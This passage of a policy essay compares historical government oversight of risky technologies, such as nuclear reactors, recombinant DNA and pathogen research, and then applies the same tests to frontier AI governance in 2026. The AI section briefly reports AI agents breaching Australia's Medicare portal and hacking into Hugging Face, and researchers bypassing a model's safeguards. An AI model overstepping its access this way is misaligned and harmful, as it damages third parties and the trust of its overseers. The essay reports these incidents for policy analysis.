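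It also helps to know when a committee last met, who sits on it and what it last refused or changed. The biosecurity board existed throughout 2013 but never met. HHS's panel did meet, but its membership was secret, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it included a critic of the research or a specialist in laboratory accidents. An annual list of members and decisions would reveal little that could help a terrorist. The 2026 policy requires both, so a missing first report would be an early warning that oversight was weakening.

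Oversight is weak from the start when a funder decides which of its own projects need outside review. NIH staff had already decided that the research was worth paying for, and referring it meant delay and possible embarrassment. The 2026 policy moves the first decision to scientists and universities, who want the grant even more. That makes the random audits essential, and observers should check each year how many the body carried out.

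Decay in oversight is harder to recognise when the rules keep changing, because each change looks like renewed attention. Between 2012 and 2026 the US government changed its approach to this research at least six times. The first Trump administration lifted the funding pause and the second imposed a ban, so the changes did not simply follow party lines. Universities spent a year preparing for the 2024 policy and then the White House replaced it, which gives them good reason to wait before spending money on the next one. Senator Rand Paul proposed a statute in 2024 that would give an independent board power to block federal funding for high-risk research. Such a board could still become inactive, but a new president could not abolish it by executive order.

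## Comparing the cases: which conditions went with effective engagement

The US government could refuse grants both during the 2014 pause on pathogen research and under the framework that replaced it, so that power does not explain why the framework seems to have caught far fewer projects than the pause did.

Comparing many cases may show what else mattered. Several researchers have tried this, mostly to learn how governments would handle artificial intelligence.

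### Earlier comparisons

In 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) asked Jonah Sinick how well policymakers had handled events resembling the invention of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most mental work. MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* lists six features that a useful case would share with AGI, including an unpredictable date, little previous experience of the threat, and policymakers who would suffer personally if they failed. Sinick thought the 2008 financial crisis was similar enough to give "some small reason" for concern. Many powerful people failed to prevent the crisis even though it hurt them, partly because no agency was responsible for some of the risks. But he relied on a single book for the crisis, and on the first 100 pages of another for the ozone layer.

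AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) describes a search for people who had worked on a severe and complex problem decades in advance, with little feedback or support from other scientists. Rick Korzekwa spent about half an hour on each of 20 leads and scored them on seven criteria. He found no clear example, and none scored above the 7.24 out of 10 he gave Leo Szilard, whom he included for comparison. Alexander Fleming's 1945 warning about antibiotic resistance came closest, at 7.11. The rankings are uncertain, because his high estimate for a case was on average 80% above his low one. More usefully, he found that people preparing for a distant threat usually got more feedback than he had expected.

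Loke, in *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, looked for scientists or companies that had restrained a technology themselves. Loke, then a summer fellow at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, spent an hour or two on each of 20 leads and analysed six. Five factors seemed to make such efforts more likely:

- the danger was easy to see;
- the government looked likely to step in otherwise;
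- the field was small;
- journals or large customers supported the effort;
- eminent scientists did too.

The two most successful efforts were the physicists' withholding of fission papers and the Asilomar conference. They had nearly all five factors, although the physicists faced no threat of regulation. Loke searched only for efforts that had begun, so the study cannot show how often the same factors were present but nobody acted.

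Vermeer examined only four technologies, but in more depth. Encryption was the only one without physical assets that a government could control, and the only one whose governance he presents as a cautionary tale. He also stresses agreement among the people involved. In 2015 scientists called for a moratorium on making heritable changes to human embryos' genes, but in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first babies born from edited embryos, and other researchers had known of his plans without stopping him. Vermeer thinks the recombinant DNA moratorium was easier to agree on because it concerned a small field and a fairly narrow question of safety.

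Aidinoff and Kaiser, in Issues in Science and Technology, examine nuclear secrecy, recombinant DNA and the polygraph, or lie detector. American courts mostly refused to accept polygraph results from the 1920s onwards, but employers were free to use them, and by 1983 those outside the federal government were giving more than a million tests a year. Aidinoff and Kaiser conclude that it is never enough for experts to police themselves, that outsiders must share in oversight, and that reviews must be repeated. Their three cases illustrate these principles but are too few to test them properly. The nuclear case also suggests that it matters which outsiders take part, since after the war the FBI and a congressional committee hounded scientists who wanted civilian control of atomic energy.

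Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, ranging from studies of the wartime bomb project to proposals based on reactor safety rules. Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it supplies concepts, warnings and ambitious ideas. But many of the works cover the same few events, so they provide fewer than 43 separate cases. None can show what would have happened if officials had chosen differently.

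### What researchers have measured about focusing events

Political scientists have tested one supposed condition, the focusing event, on much more data. Most of that data concerns shootings and natural disasters, so it is only indirect evidence about new technologies.

Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, studied natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most of them changed which issues dominated debate in their field. Such shifts in debate do not necessarily change the law. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019), in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, found that an American state's legislature considers 15% more firearm bills in the year after a mass shooting there. Their data covered more than 20,000 bills and nearly 3,200 enacted laws, according to Poliquin. They found no significant effect on the number of laws that tighten gun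 restrictions, but the number that loosened them doubled where Republicans controlled the legislature.

*Are Politicians Responsive to Mass Shootings?* (Chen and Kappelman, 2025) uses individual votes to estimate the positions of 14,585 state legislators on gun policy between 2011 and 2022. It compares how legislators' positions changed after a shooting in their own district with how other legislators' positions changed over the same period. Across 53 shootings, the average effect was close to zero, and the data rule out anything larger than about a fifth of the normal spread between legislators. One Republican said party leaders had warned him against speaking about gun control after a shooting in his district. He said they told him that defending him at the next election would cost a million dollars per tweet, but Chen and Kappelman could not confirm this.

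Their method would miss a shooting that influenced every legislator in the country equally. Still, the two studies fit together well. Shootings put guns on the agenda, but the party in power decides how to respond, and may do the opposite of what campaigners wanted.

The results for natural disasters are similar. Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, compared 85 countries' exposure to floods, earthquakes and other hazards with later changes in their policies for reducing disaster risk. Most countries reported progress, but those with more frequent or severe disasters did not report more than the others. Chile and Japan both suffered unusually large losses, but Chile then reported one of the biggest improvements in the data while Japan reported none.

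An obvious weakness of these scores is that governments graded themselves. The scores also cover general disaster planning, so Japan's zero evidently doesn't reflect the nuclear regulator the country created in 2012. The study is good evidence that disasters do not reliably improve national planning, but weaker evidence about any one industry.

Policy windows are harder to measure than focusing events, because a window through which no law passed leaves little trace.

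### The cases side by side

The table applies nine possible conditions to seventeen cases. The first ten changed what developers did, at least in part. The last seven changed little or nothing. The conditions are:

- Danger: officials had a numerical estimate of the harm, or it had already happened. "Part" means they had only a plausible account of how it could happen.
- Sponsor: the risk had a sponsor in government.
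- Leverage: the body had leverage over a limited number of developers.
- Independent: the body did not also fund, build or promote the technology.
- Expertise: it had its own specialists.
- Scrutiny: outsiders could see its decisions or take part in them.
- Revisable: it had a workable procedure for changing its rules.
- Event: a focusing event came shortly before.
- State interest: the policy suited what the governments concerned already wanted.

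Y means yes, P part, N no, ? uncertain, and – not applicable.

| Case | Danger | Sponsor | Leverage | Independent | Expertise | Scrutiny | Revisable | Event | State interest | Result on the four tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bush's uranium programme, 1941–42 | Y | Y | Y | N | Y | N | – | N | Y | Passes all |
| NIH guidelines, 1976–79 | P | Y | Y | N | Y | Y | N | N | P | Weak on information |
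| Cambridge ordinance, 1977 | P | Y | Y | Y | P | Y | Y | N | P | Passes all, then lapses |
| Britain's GMAG and HSE, from 1978 | P | ? | Y | Y | Y | P | Y | P | P | Passes all |
| AEC reactor licensing, to 1974 | Y | Y | Y | N | Y | P | Y | N | N | Partial consequence |
| NRC, after 1979 | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | P | Passes all, with lapses |
| Encryption export controls, to 2000 | P | Y | P | Y | Y | P | Y | N | P | Partial authority |
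| Non-Proliferation Treaty, from 1968 | Y | ? | P | P | Y | P | P | ? | Y | Partial information and consequence |
| Montreal Protocol, from 1987 | Y | ? | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | Passes all |
| Pathogen funding pause, 2014–17 | P | ? | Y | P | Y | P | ? | Y | P | Partial information |
| Uranium Committee, 1939–40 | P | N | N | N | P | N | – | N | Y | Close to token |
| Japan's NISA, to 2011 | Y | N | Y | N | N | ? | ? | N | N | Token on flooding |
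| Clipper chip, 1993–96 | P | Y | N | P | Y | P | ? | N | P | Close to token |
| Voluntary nanomaterial schemes, 2006–09 | P | P | N | Y | Y | Y | – | N | P | Token in Britain, slightly more in the US |
| Baruch Plan, 1946–49 | Y | Y | N | N | Y | P | N | Y | N | Token |
| Biological Weapons Convention, from 1972 | P | Y | N | – | N | N | N | N | N | Token for the Soviet Union |
| Pathogen framework, 2017–23 | P | N | Y | N | Y | N | ? | N | P | Apparently close to token |

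The table leaves out British embryo research, where the main objection was moral, and the American pathogen policy of July 2026, which is too new to judge.

### Leverage holds up

Eight of the ten cases that changed developers' conduct had full leverage, and the other two had some. Five of the seven that changed little had none. If those five had been distributed at random among the seventeen cases, the chance of all five falling among the seven that changed little would be about 1 in 300.

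Part of this pattern could come from the definitions, because leverage helps give a body authority, and authority is one of the four tests. Comparing leverage with the overall result would partly mean comparing it with itself. The table therefore separates the cases by consequence alone, a test that a body can still fail if it has leverage but never uses it.

Leverage is not enough to make government involvement effective. In two cases, agencies had leverage but did not fully use it. NISA, Japan's nuclear regulator, could have ordered flood protection at Fukushima, and the funding agencies could have sent many more proposals for review.

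It is harder to say whether a government can manage without compulsion. British scientists sent GMAG many proposals before they had to, but they may have expected compulsion, which is how Loke's second factor would work. American biotechnology companies are harder to explain this way, because most of them followed NIH's guidelines voluntarily and kept doing so after Congress had given up on a law. By then NIH had relaxed the rules, so complying was little burden. Voluntary restraint seems to last when it is easy, or when people think the alternative is worse.

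When neither is true, it tends to break down. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* describes a dispute among astronomers about sending messages to possible aliens. Some feared that this would attract hostile attention and asked colleagues to wait for a wider discussion. In 2007 an international committee drafted a principle that a broadly representative body should decide whether to send messages, but nobody adopted it. The committee had nothing it could withhold from astronomers, who sent further messages, one as recently as 2017.

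The best evidence comes from cases in which the same government tried to influence similar people with and without leverage. American officials had the NSA's expertise behind both the encryption export controls and the Clipper chip, but companies weakened their products to get export licences, while hardly anyone chose to buy the chip. EPA could demand tests of new nanomaterials, but few companies volunteered to test existing ones. American judges could keep polygraph results out of court but had no say over their use in hiring. The technology and the country stayed the same within each pair, so neither can explain the difference in results.

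A government's leverage depends largely on the technology, because a few large reactors are easier to control than software that is easy to copy. This limits what officials can do, but laws can also create some leverage. France's compulsory nanomaterial register, for example, drew far more companies than Britain's voluntary scheme.

### A focusing event does not

Governments have changed conduct without a disaster to prompt them. Of the ten cases that changed conduct, five clearly did not follow a focusing event such as a disaster. Bush's programme, for example, began to expand before Pearl Harbor, and NIH wrote its guidelines although nobody had fallen ill. Only three cases clearly followed a focusing event: the NRC's reforms after Three Mile Island, the Montreal Protocol and the pathogen funding pause.

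One of the seven cases that changed little followed an event, the bombing of Hiroshima. A more powerful demonstration is hard to imagine, and the bombing led to a serious American proposal, but the Soviet Union still had no reason to accept the proposal. Four of the seventeen cases followed an event, and three of those four were among the ten successes. Chance alone would put three or more there 44% of the time.

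Officials had already taken up the risk in all seventeen cases, so the table cannot show whether events help to get their attention. The research on shootings suggests that they do, and Hiroshima put atomic weapons on every government's agenda.

The table suggests that an event is most useful to a body that already has power. The NRC could order changes at every American reactor before Three Mile Island, and the accident gave it a reason to do so. The White House already had the power to stop NIH grants before the laboratory lapses of 2014. Baruch also had an event to point to, but he could not offer Stalin anything he needed. People waiting for a disaster to make a government act would probably do better to work on getting a regulator the power to refuse something.

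### The other conditions

A precise estimate of the danger mattered a great deal for the atomic bomb, where officials were deciding whether to spend a fortune, but less for recombinant DNA. AI Impacts quotes Paul Berg as saying in 2015 that his committee thought the experiments "probably had little or no risk", but that nobody could say the risk was zero. Officials need to know how the harm would happen, and a numerical estimate helps most when they must weigh the danger against a large cost.

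Calculating a risk does not end arguments about whether it is acceptable either. In 1999 physicists calculated that the chance of a new particle collider destroying the Earth was at most 2 in 100 million, which they called a safe bound. The physicist Adrian Kent replied that with six billion people alive, this could mean 120 expected deaths, and that nobody would allow an experiment certain to kill 120 people.

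Six of the ten cases that changed conduct clearly had a sponsor, and the other four are uncertain. But Clipper, the Baruch Plan and the Biological Weapons Convention, three of the seven cases that changed little, also had backing from a president or his administration. A sponsor can find money and push a decision through his own government, but he cannot make foreign customers buy a Clipper telephone or Soviet scientists close a laboratory.

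Nearly every case involved experts, so their presence does little to distinguish effective engagement from ineffective. Clipper failed even though some of the world's best cryptographers worked on it. A lack of expertise seems to be a better sign of ineffective engagement, since NISA lacked it and relied on the companies it was supposed to inspect.

Public scrutiny mostly gave people better information. A reporter exposed the insulin-gene breach that NIH had missed, but outsiders could not judge the HHS panel's reviews because of the secrecy around it. Scrutiny did not give officials power, though. EPA published the disappointing results of its nanomaterials scheme, and companies still stayed away. Bush's programme had no public scrutiny. This suited a wartime weapons project, but it also meant that hardly anyone discussed how to control the weapon.

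Being able to revise rules matters more later on than at the start. NIH's guidelines stopped changing only after they had altered how scientists worked, while the Montreal Protocol's members could tighten their limits quickly. But American pathogen policy shows that rules can also be too easy to replace.

State interest seems to have decided whether treaties succeeded. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Montreal Protocol suited the most powerful governments involved, but the Baruch Plan and the ban on biological weapons did not suit the Soviet Union. The pattern is weaker within a single country. The AEC imposed some real safety requirements even though the government badly wanted more reactors.

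### How far to trust the table

The seventeen cases are a small sample, and not a random one. They are included because they left good records, which usually means that something dramatic happened or famous people took part. A warning that one official read and filed away would never appear. Several cases also share a country, an agency or people, so they are not fully independent. The 1 in 300 figure for leverage therefore overstates the strength of the evidence.

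Anyone who fills in such a table already knows how each case turned out, and that can affect the coding. NISA gets a Y for danger because its officials knew that a tsunami could disable Fukushima. At the time, this was one of many warnings about many plants, and if the tsunami had never come, a historian might have coded it as speculative.

Among the four treaties and treaty proposals, the two that suited the great powers were also the only two with any leverage, so the table does not show which of these conditions mattered. They may not even be separate, since powerful governments tend to supply leverage for the treaties they want.

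Researchers also disagree about what counts as success. Vermeer defines a governance failure as a bad outcome that results from a breach of existing controls. The British nanomaterials scheme could not fail by that standard, because there were no controls to breach. Loke asked whether scientists or companies would start to restrain themselves, which they can do without any government. Even simple facts depend on how researchers define their categories. Vermeer codes genetic engineering as not dual-use because he treats biological weapons separately, although NIH's advisory committee had to consider such weapons in 1982.

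A single coding decision can change the conclusion about whether independence matters. Ten cases had full leverage. Four of those had fully independent bodies, and all four changed what developers did. The other six lacked fully independent bodies, and two of them, NISA and the 2017 pathogen framework, changed little. This seems to support the common view that a regulator should not promote what it regulates.

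If the 2017 framework worked by deterrence, which the available evidence can't rule out, it would count as a success, and the table's case for independence would rest on one Japanese agency. That case is not strong even with the framework counted as a failure, because two failures placed at random among those ten cases would both land in the group of six a third of the time.

Records of what officials knew and did in individual cases make a better argument for independence than a count of Ys and Ns. For example, the AEC hid the results of the Idaho cooling tests while it was seeking support for its breeder programme, and the British estimate changed Bush's mind in 1941. The table is best for ruling out conditions that plainly fail, such as the need for a disaster. To learn whether a condition caused anything, one has to examine the individual case.

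### A checklist

These questions are for someone judging or designing a government's response to a new technology. The last column rates the evidence from these cases.

| Question | Evidence behind it | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| What can the body withhold, and do all the important developers need it? | No case that changed conduct lacked leverage entirely; five of the seven that changed little did | Strong |
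| Has it used that power against someone who objected? | NISA and the 2017 pathogen framework had leverage and rarely used it | Moderate |
| Does the agreement suit every government that must obey it? | The Baruch Plan and the Biological Weapons Convention failed with the Soviet Union; the Montreal Protocol won China and India over with money | Moderate |
| Do the same officials fund, build or promote the technology? | The AEC hid test results, but NIH changed conduct despite the conflict | Moderate |
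| Can officials say how the harm would happen, and how large it might be? | Bush acted after the British estimate; NIH acted without one | Moderate |
| Who is pushing for this, and what happens when they leave? | Fredrickson spent half his time on recombinant DNA; the 2026 pathogen policy ran ten months late after the official leading it left | Suggestive |
| Can outsiders see what the body refused or changed? | A reporter found the breach that NIH had missed; nobody outside could assess the HHS panel | Moderate |
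| Is there a written procedure for changing the rules? | NIH's guidelines froze without one; the Montreal Protocol tightened quickly with one | Moderate |
| If there has just been an accident, who has the power to use it? | Shootings brought 15% more bills but no significant rise in stricter laws; Three Mile Island changed a regulator that already had authority | Strong for attention, moderate for results |

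## Applying the same tests to artificial intelligence, 2023–2026

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies train large models on enormous amounts of text and other data. The most capable, called frontier models, can write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The 2026 International AI Safety Report divides the risks into misuse, such as help with cyberattacks; malfunctions, including loss of control over a system; and wider effects, such as mass job losses, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

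Governments have dealt seriously with these risks for less than four years, so it is too early to say whether their efforts have reduced the risks. The four tests can still show how much officials have been able to do by December 2026.

### From the first warnings to the order of June 2026

In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. No leading developer stopped. The signers were asking for a moratorium, as Paul Berg and his colleagues had in 1974, but few of them ran the laboratories that would have had to stop. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of researchers in signing a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

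The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, held a summit on the issue at Bletchley Park that November. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration was not binding, but Britain and the United States also announced institutes to test models, and Britain's institute outlasted Sunak's government.

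President Joe Biden had signed an executive order days before the summit, requiring companies to report to the government if they trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and to share their safety test results. President Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. He then spent much of 2025 and early 2026 keeping the federal government out of the industry and trying to stop states from regulating it, according to PYMNTS.

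Anthropic's Mythos model changed the White House's policy. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 but withheld it from the public because it was so good at finding flaws in software. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that by May the White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models. Mythos was a focusing event, though it demonstrated a capability rather than causing a disaster.

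The White House invited technology executives to watch Trump sign an order, then cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand. Calls from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and other technology leaders reportedly derailed the signing, according to Lawfare. Twelve days later, on 2 June, Trump signed a version that gave the government 30 days, rather than 90, to examine a model.

### Authority: a voluntary framework and an export letter

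The text of the order, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes a voluntary process:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of cyber ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. The developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.
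3. The developer and the government choose which partners get early access, so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. Officials completed a more detailed framework by August but did not publish it. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covers only closed models, whose developers do not release the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk.

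A company could refuse to take part in any of this. But ten days after Trump signed the order, the government had shown that it could use export controls against a company that released a model officials considered unsafe.

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations working on cyber defence. The government then learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. On the afternoon of 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company took the models offline for everyone because it could not reliably check its users' nationality. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the order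 the most significant American step yet to restrict access to advanced models.

The legal basis was weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that export rules let the department tell a single company by confidential letter that it needs a licence. The rule cited in the letter concerns military-intelligence users from certain countries, such as Russia and China, but the letter covered every foreign national. It is also doubtful that answering a foreigner's question counts as exporting the model, since the user never sees the weights. Another firm sued over the order on 23 June.

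The department lifted the controls a week later, before any court had settled the question. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for future models. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said he could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments.

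The government therefore has real authority over American companies that sell access to closed models, but that authority is less secure than it looked in June. A company that could verify its users' nationality might keep serving Americans, and one willing to challenge the government in court might win.

The European Union has a firmer legal basis in its AI Act, which became law in 2024. Since August 2025 the Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models, and those with the most capable models must assess serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission's power to fine these developers was due to begin in August 2026. But in July 2026 an amendment postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*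 (2026).

### Capacity: who can test a frontier model

Britain started its AI safety institute with £100 million, and by 2025 the institute had more than 100 technical staff and priority access to publicly funded supercomputers. The American institute began with far less. Congress allowed it up to $10 million in 2024. Both dropped "safety" from their names in 2025, when the British institute became the AI Security Institute and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

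These budgets are tiny compared with the companies' budgets, but testing a model costs much less than training one. CAISI has found problems that mattered. In September 2025 OpenAI said that CAISI had found two security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent product and that the company had fixed them within one business day.

The 2026 order had the NSA, rather than CAISI's parent agency, decide which models to cover. This makes sense for cyberattacks, on which the NSA has more expertise than almost anyone, but less sense for biological weapons or loss of control, which the order's tests do not cover. The order also provided no new money.

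Anthropic has promised to supply some of the missing capacity by assigning technical staff to work beside government evaluators and giving the evaluators "a significant compute allocation". This will probably improve the tests, but it leaves the evaluators dependent on a company they are evaluating, as Japan's nuclear inspectors were before Fukushima. It would be a good sign if CAISI ran its most important tests with computers and specialists that no developer pays for.

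### Information: what governments learn, and when

American and British officials helped test Fable's safeguards before its launch, but the government learned about the June bypass from Amazon's researchers. This suggests that governments need a reliable way to hear what outsiders find. It does not necessarily mean that official testing failed, because no tester can try everything.

They also need to hear about accidents. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. Nobody told the Australian government until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

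In July OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into another company, Hugging Face, and Anthropic later confirmed three similar incidents of its own (Forlini 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Since January 2026 California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. But the law defines such incidents narrowly, and the reports go to a Californian agency, so they would not have helped Australia. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, concluded that voluntary reports "have proven insufficient" and called for mandatory reporting and powers to investigate serious incidents.

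The American government has been secretive about its own rules. An official told The Next Web that its AI testing framework was unclassified but that this did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the documents (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The administration reached an agreement with the group in September but then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the withheld records total 60 pages, including a seven-page framework dated 31 July.

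The government has a good reason to keep the cyber tests secret, because publishing them could help a developer train a model to score just below the threshold. That reason does not apply to the names of the officials who review models or the criteria for choosing trusted partners. The government can still learn about models despite the secrecy, but no one else can check what it does with the information. In October, Adam Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, noted that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covers (Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*).

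### Consequence: decisions that changed a release

Officials changed two major releases in the summer of 2026.

| Date | Government decision | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic withdrew both models for all users |
| 26 June | Partial approval for Mythos 5 | Anthropic restored it to selected US organisations |
| 26 June | Request to limit GPT-5.6 | OpenAI released it only to a small group of partners |
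| 30 June | End of the export controls | Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day |
| Early July | Approval for a wide launch of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI launched it on 9 July |

This is much better evidence than a signed statement. Anthropic kept a product off the market for 19 days, and OpenAI delayed the general release of one of its own for about two weeks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said publicly that the delay was "at the request of the US government". Since the order described participation as voluntary, the export controls on Anthropic probably helped persuade him.

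It is less clear whether the intervention made anyone safer. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless programming requests. But Anthropic found that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws. If so, withdrawing Fable denied attackers very little. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but other researchers can check it because they have access to most of those models.

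A senior administration official instead blamed the export controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns, according to Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). In *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, Transformer suspected a different motive, because the government was already fighting Anthropic over military uses of its models. The Defense Department had been trying since February to designate the company a "supply chain risk".

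Outsiders cannot tell which motive mattered more, because the letter did not explain the security concern in detail. This uncertainty is a practical problem even if officials acted in good faith. If companies think the government punishes its opponents, they will put effort into staying friendly with it, which does not make their models safer.

The table applies the tests to the main arrangements that now exist.

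| Test | US framework and export controls | British institute | EU rules for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Strong in practice over closed American models, but legally uncertain | None; companies take part voluntarily | Clear in law, with fines |
| Capacity | Strong on cyberattacks, uncertain on other risks | Strong for testing | Harder to judge, since enforcement is new |
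| Information | Early access to some models; incidents often reach officials late | Early access to some models | Legal duty to document models and report serious incidents |
| Consequence | Changed two releases in 2026 | Can prompt fixes, but cannot stop a release | Too early to judge |

American engagement is therefore more than token, though it does not pass all four tests. The best evidence that it is more than token comes from June and early July, before the framework existed. Because the framework is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether it has changed any release since.

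### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. At the launch, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

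The Accord originally had no dates, but on 3 December a government task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, agreed on some with the companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists these dates. The table adds evidence that would suggest each commitment is having an effect.

| Deadline | Commitment | Sign that it is effective | Sign that it is token |
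|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team delays or changes a release | The company renames an existing team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor sees unreleased models and reports problems | The auditor sees only documents the company selects |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap for technical safety controls | The company meets dates it would otherwise have missed | The roadmap lists work already under way |
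| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | The company has to change something to comply | The standards describe existing practice |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee | The committee orders management to fix a fault | The committee meets once and approves everything |

It is too early to tell whether the Accord is effective or token. Companies can meet the first deadlines just by hiring people and publishing plans, so a good result in January will reveal little. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so their first reports are the most useful thing to watch for. The Accord will look token if no report has appeared by the end of 2027, or if a company misses a deadline and faces no consequences.

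Anyone who wants to measure the Accord's effect should record the companies' safety practices now. Otherwise it will be hard to distinguish changes it caused from things the companies were already doing.

The Accord has better prospects than the voluntary nanomaterial schemes had. It covers six well-known companies rather than an unknown number of small ones, and those six have seen the government force a product off the market. But the NRC backs the nuclear industry's inspections of its own plants, while the Accord is backed only by the export controls, which a court might strike down. The Accord also leaves out other companies that develop frontier models, such as Microsoft.

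### How AI differs from the earlier cases

NIH could refuse grants to biologists, but private AI companies raise their own money and employ many of the leading experts. The government also buys and promotes AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the June order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. The Atomic Energy Commission had the same conflict between promoting a technology and controlling it.

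**Speed.** NIH issued its guidelines almost two years after the Berg letter. In 2026, Fable 5 was withdrawn three days after its release. A rule that takes a year to write may describe models nobody uses any more. This favours rules about how a company tests its models over rules about particular models, and it makes a written procedure for revising them more important than it was for recombinant DNA.

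**Software that can be copied.** In the 1990s, officials could not recall encryption programs once people had copied them. Closed AI models are easier to control because customers use them over the internet while the weights stay on the company's computers, so Anthropic could switch off Fable within hours. Open models, whose weights anyone can download, are much more like the encryption programs. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) points out that developers lose control once they publish the weights, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The American framework excludes open models, so it will matter less if they become as dangerous as the closed models it covers.

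Experts disagree about whether people could lose control of advanced AI, and no test can settle the question yet. AI's cyber abilities are easier to demonstrate, which is probably why the White House started with them. But even there, Anthropic and the government disagreed about how much one bypass mattered.

Anthropic and several other companies have begun drafting a method for scoring such bypasses by how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easy they are to use, and how easy they are to find. Anthropic says the June bypass would score very low on added ability, because weaker models could do the same things.

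This resembles Sydney Brenner's method for rating recombinant DNA experiments, and it could be just as useful here, provided someone other than the developers checks the scores.

### Too little or too much

Critics who think the government is doing too little usually object first that its oversight is voluntary. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, argues that the June order created the framework for a workable system but failed to make it mandatory. Forlini reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

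Others think the government has already gone too far. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* argues that licensing would slow progress and protect established companies from new competitors. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that restrictions on American models could help Chinese rivals. The James Madison Institute fears that an administration able to hold up a company's revenue could extract concessions from it, including limits on speech.

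The framework seems likely to leave out companies with less advanced systems, which weakens the argument about competitors. RANE's argument is stronger, since customers who lose access to an American model may turn to a Chinese one. After June some European lawmakers described American control over access as a "kill switch" and wanted Europe to develop its own AI. A delay of two or three weeks would probably drive away few customers, but unpredictable withdrawals of access could drive away many.

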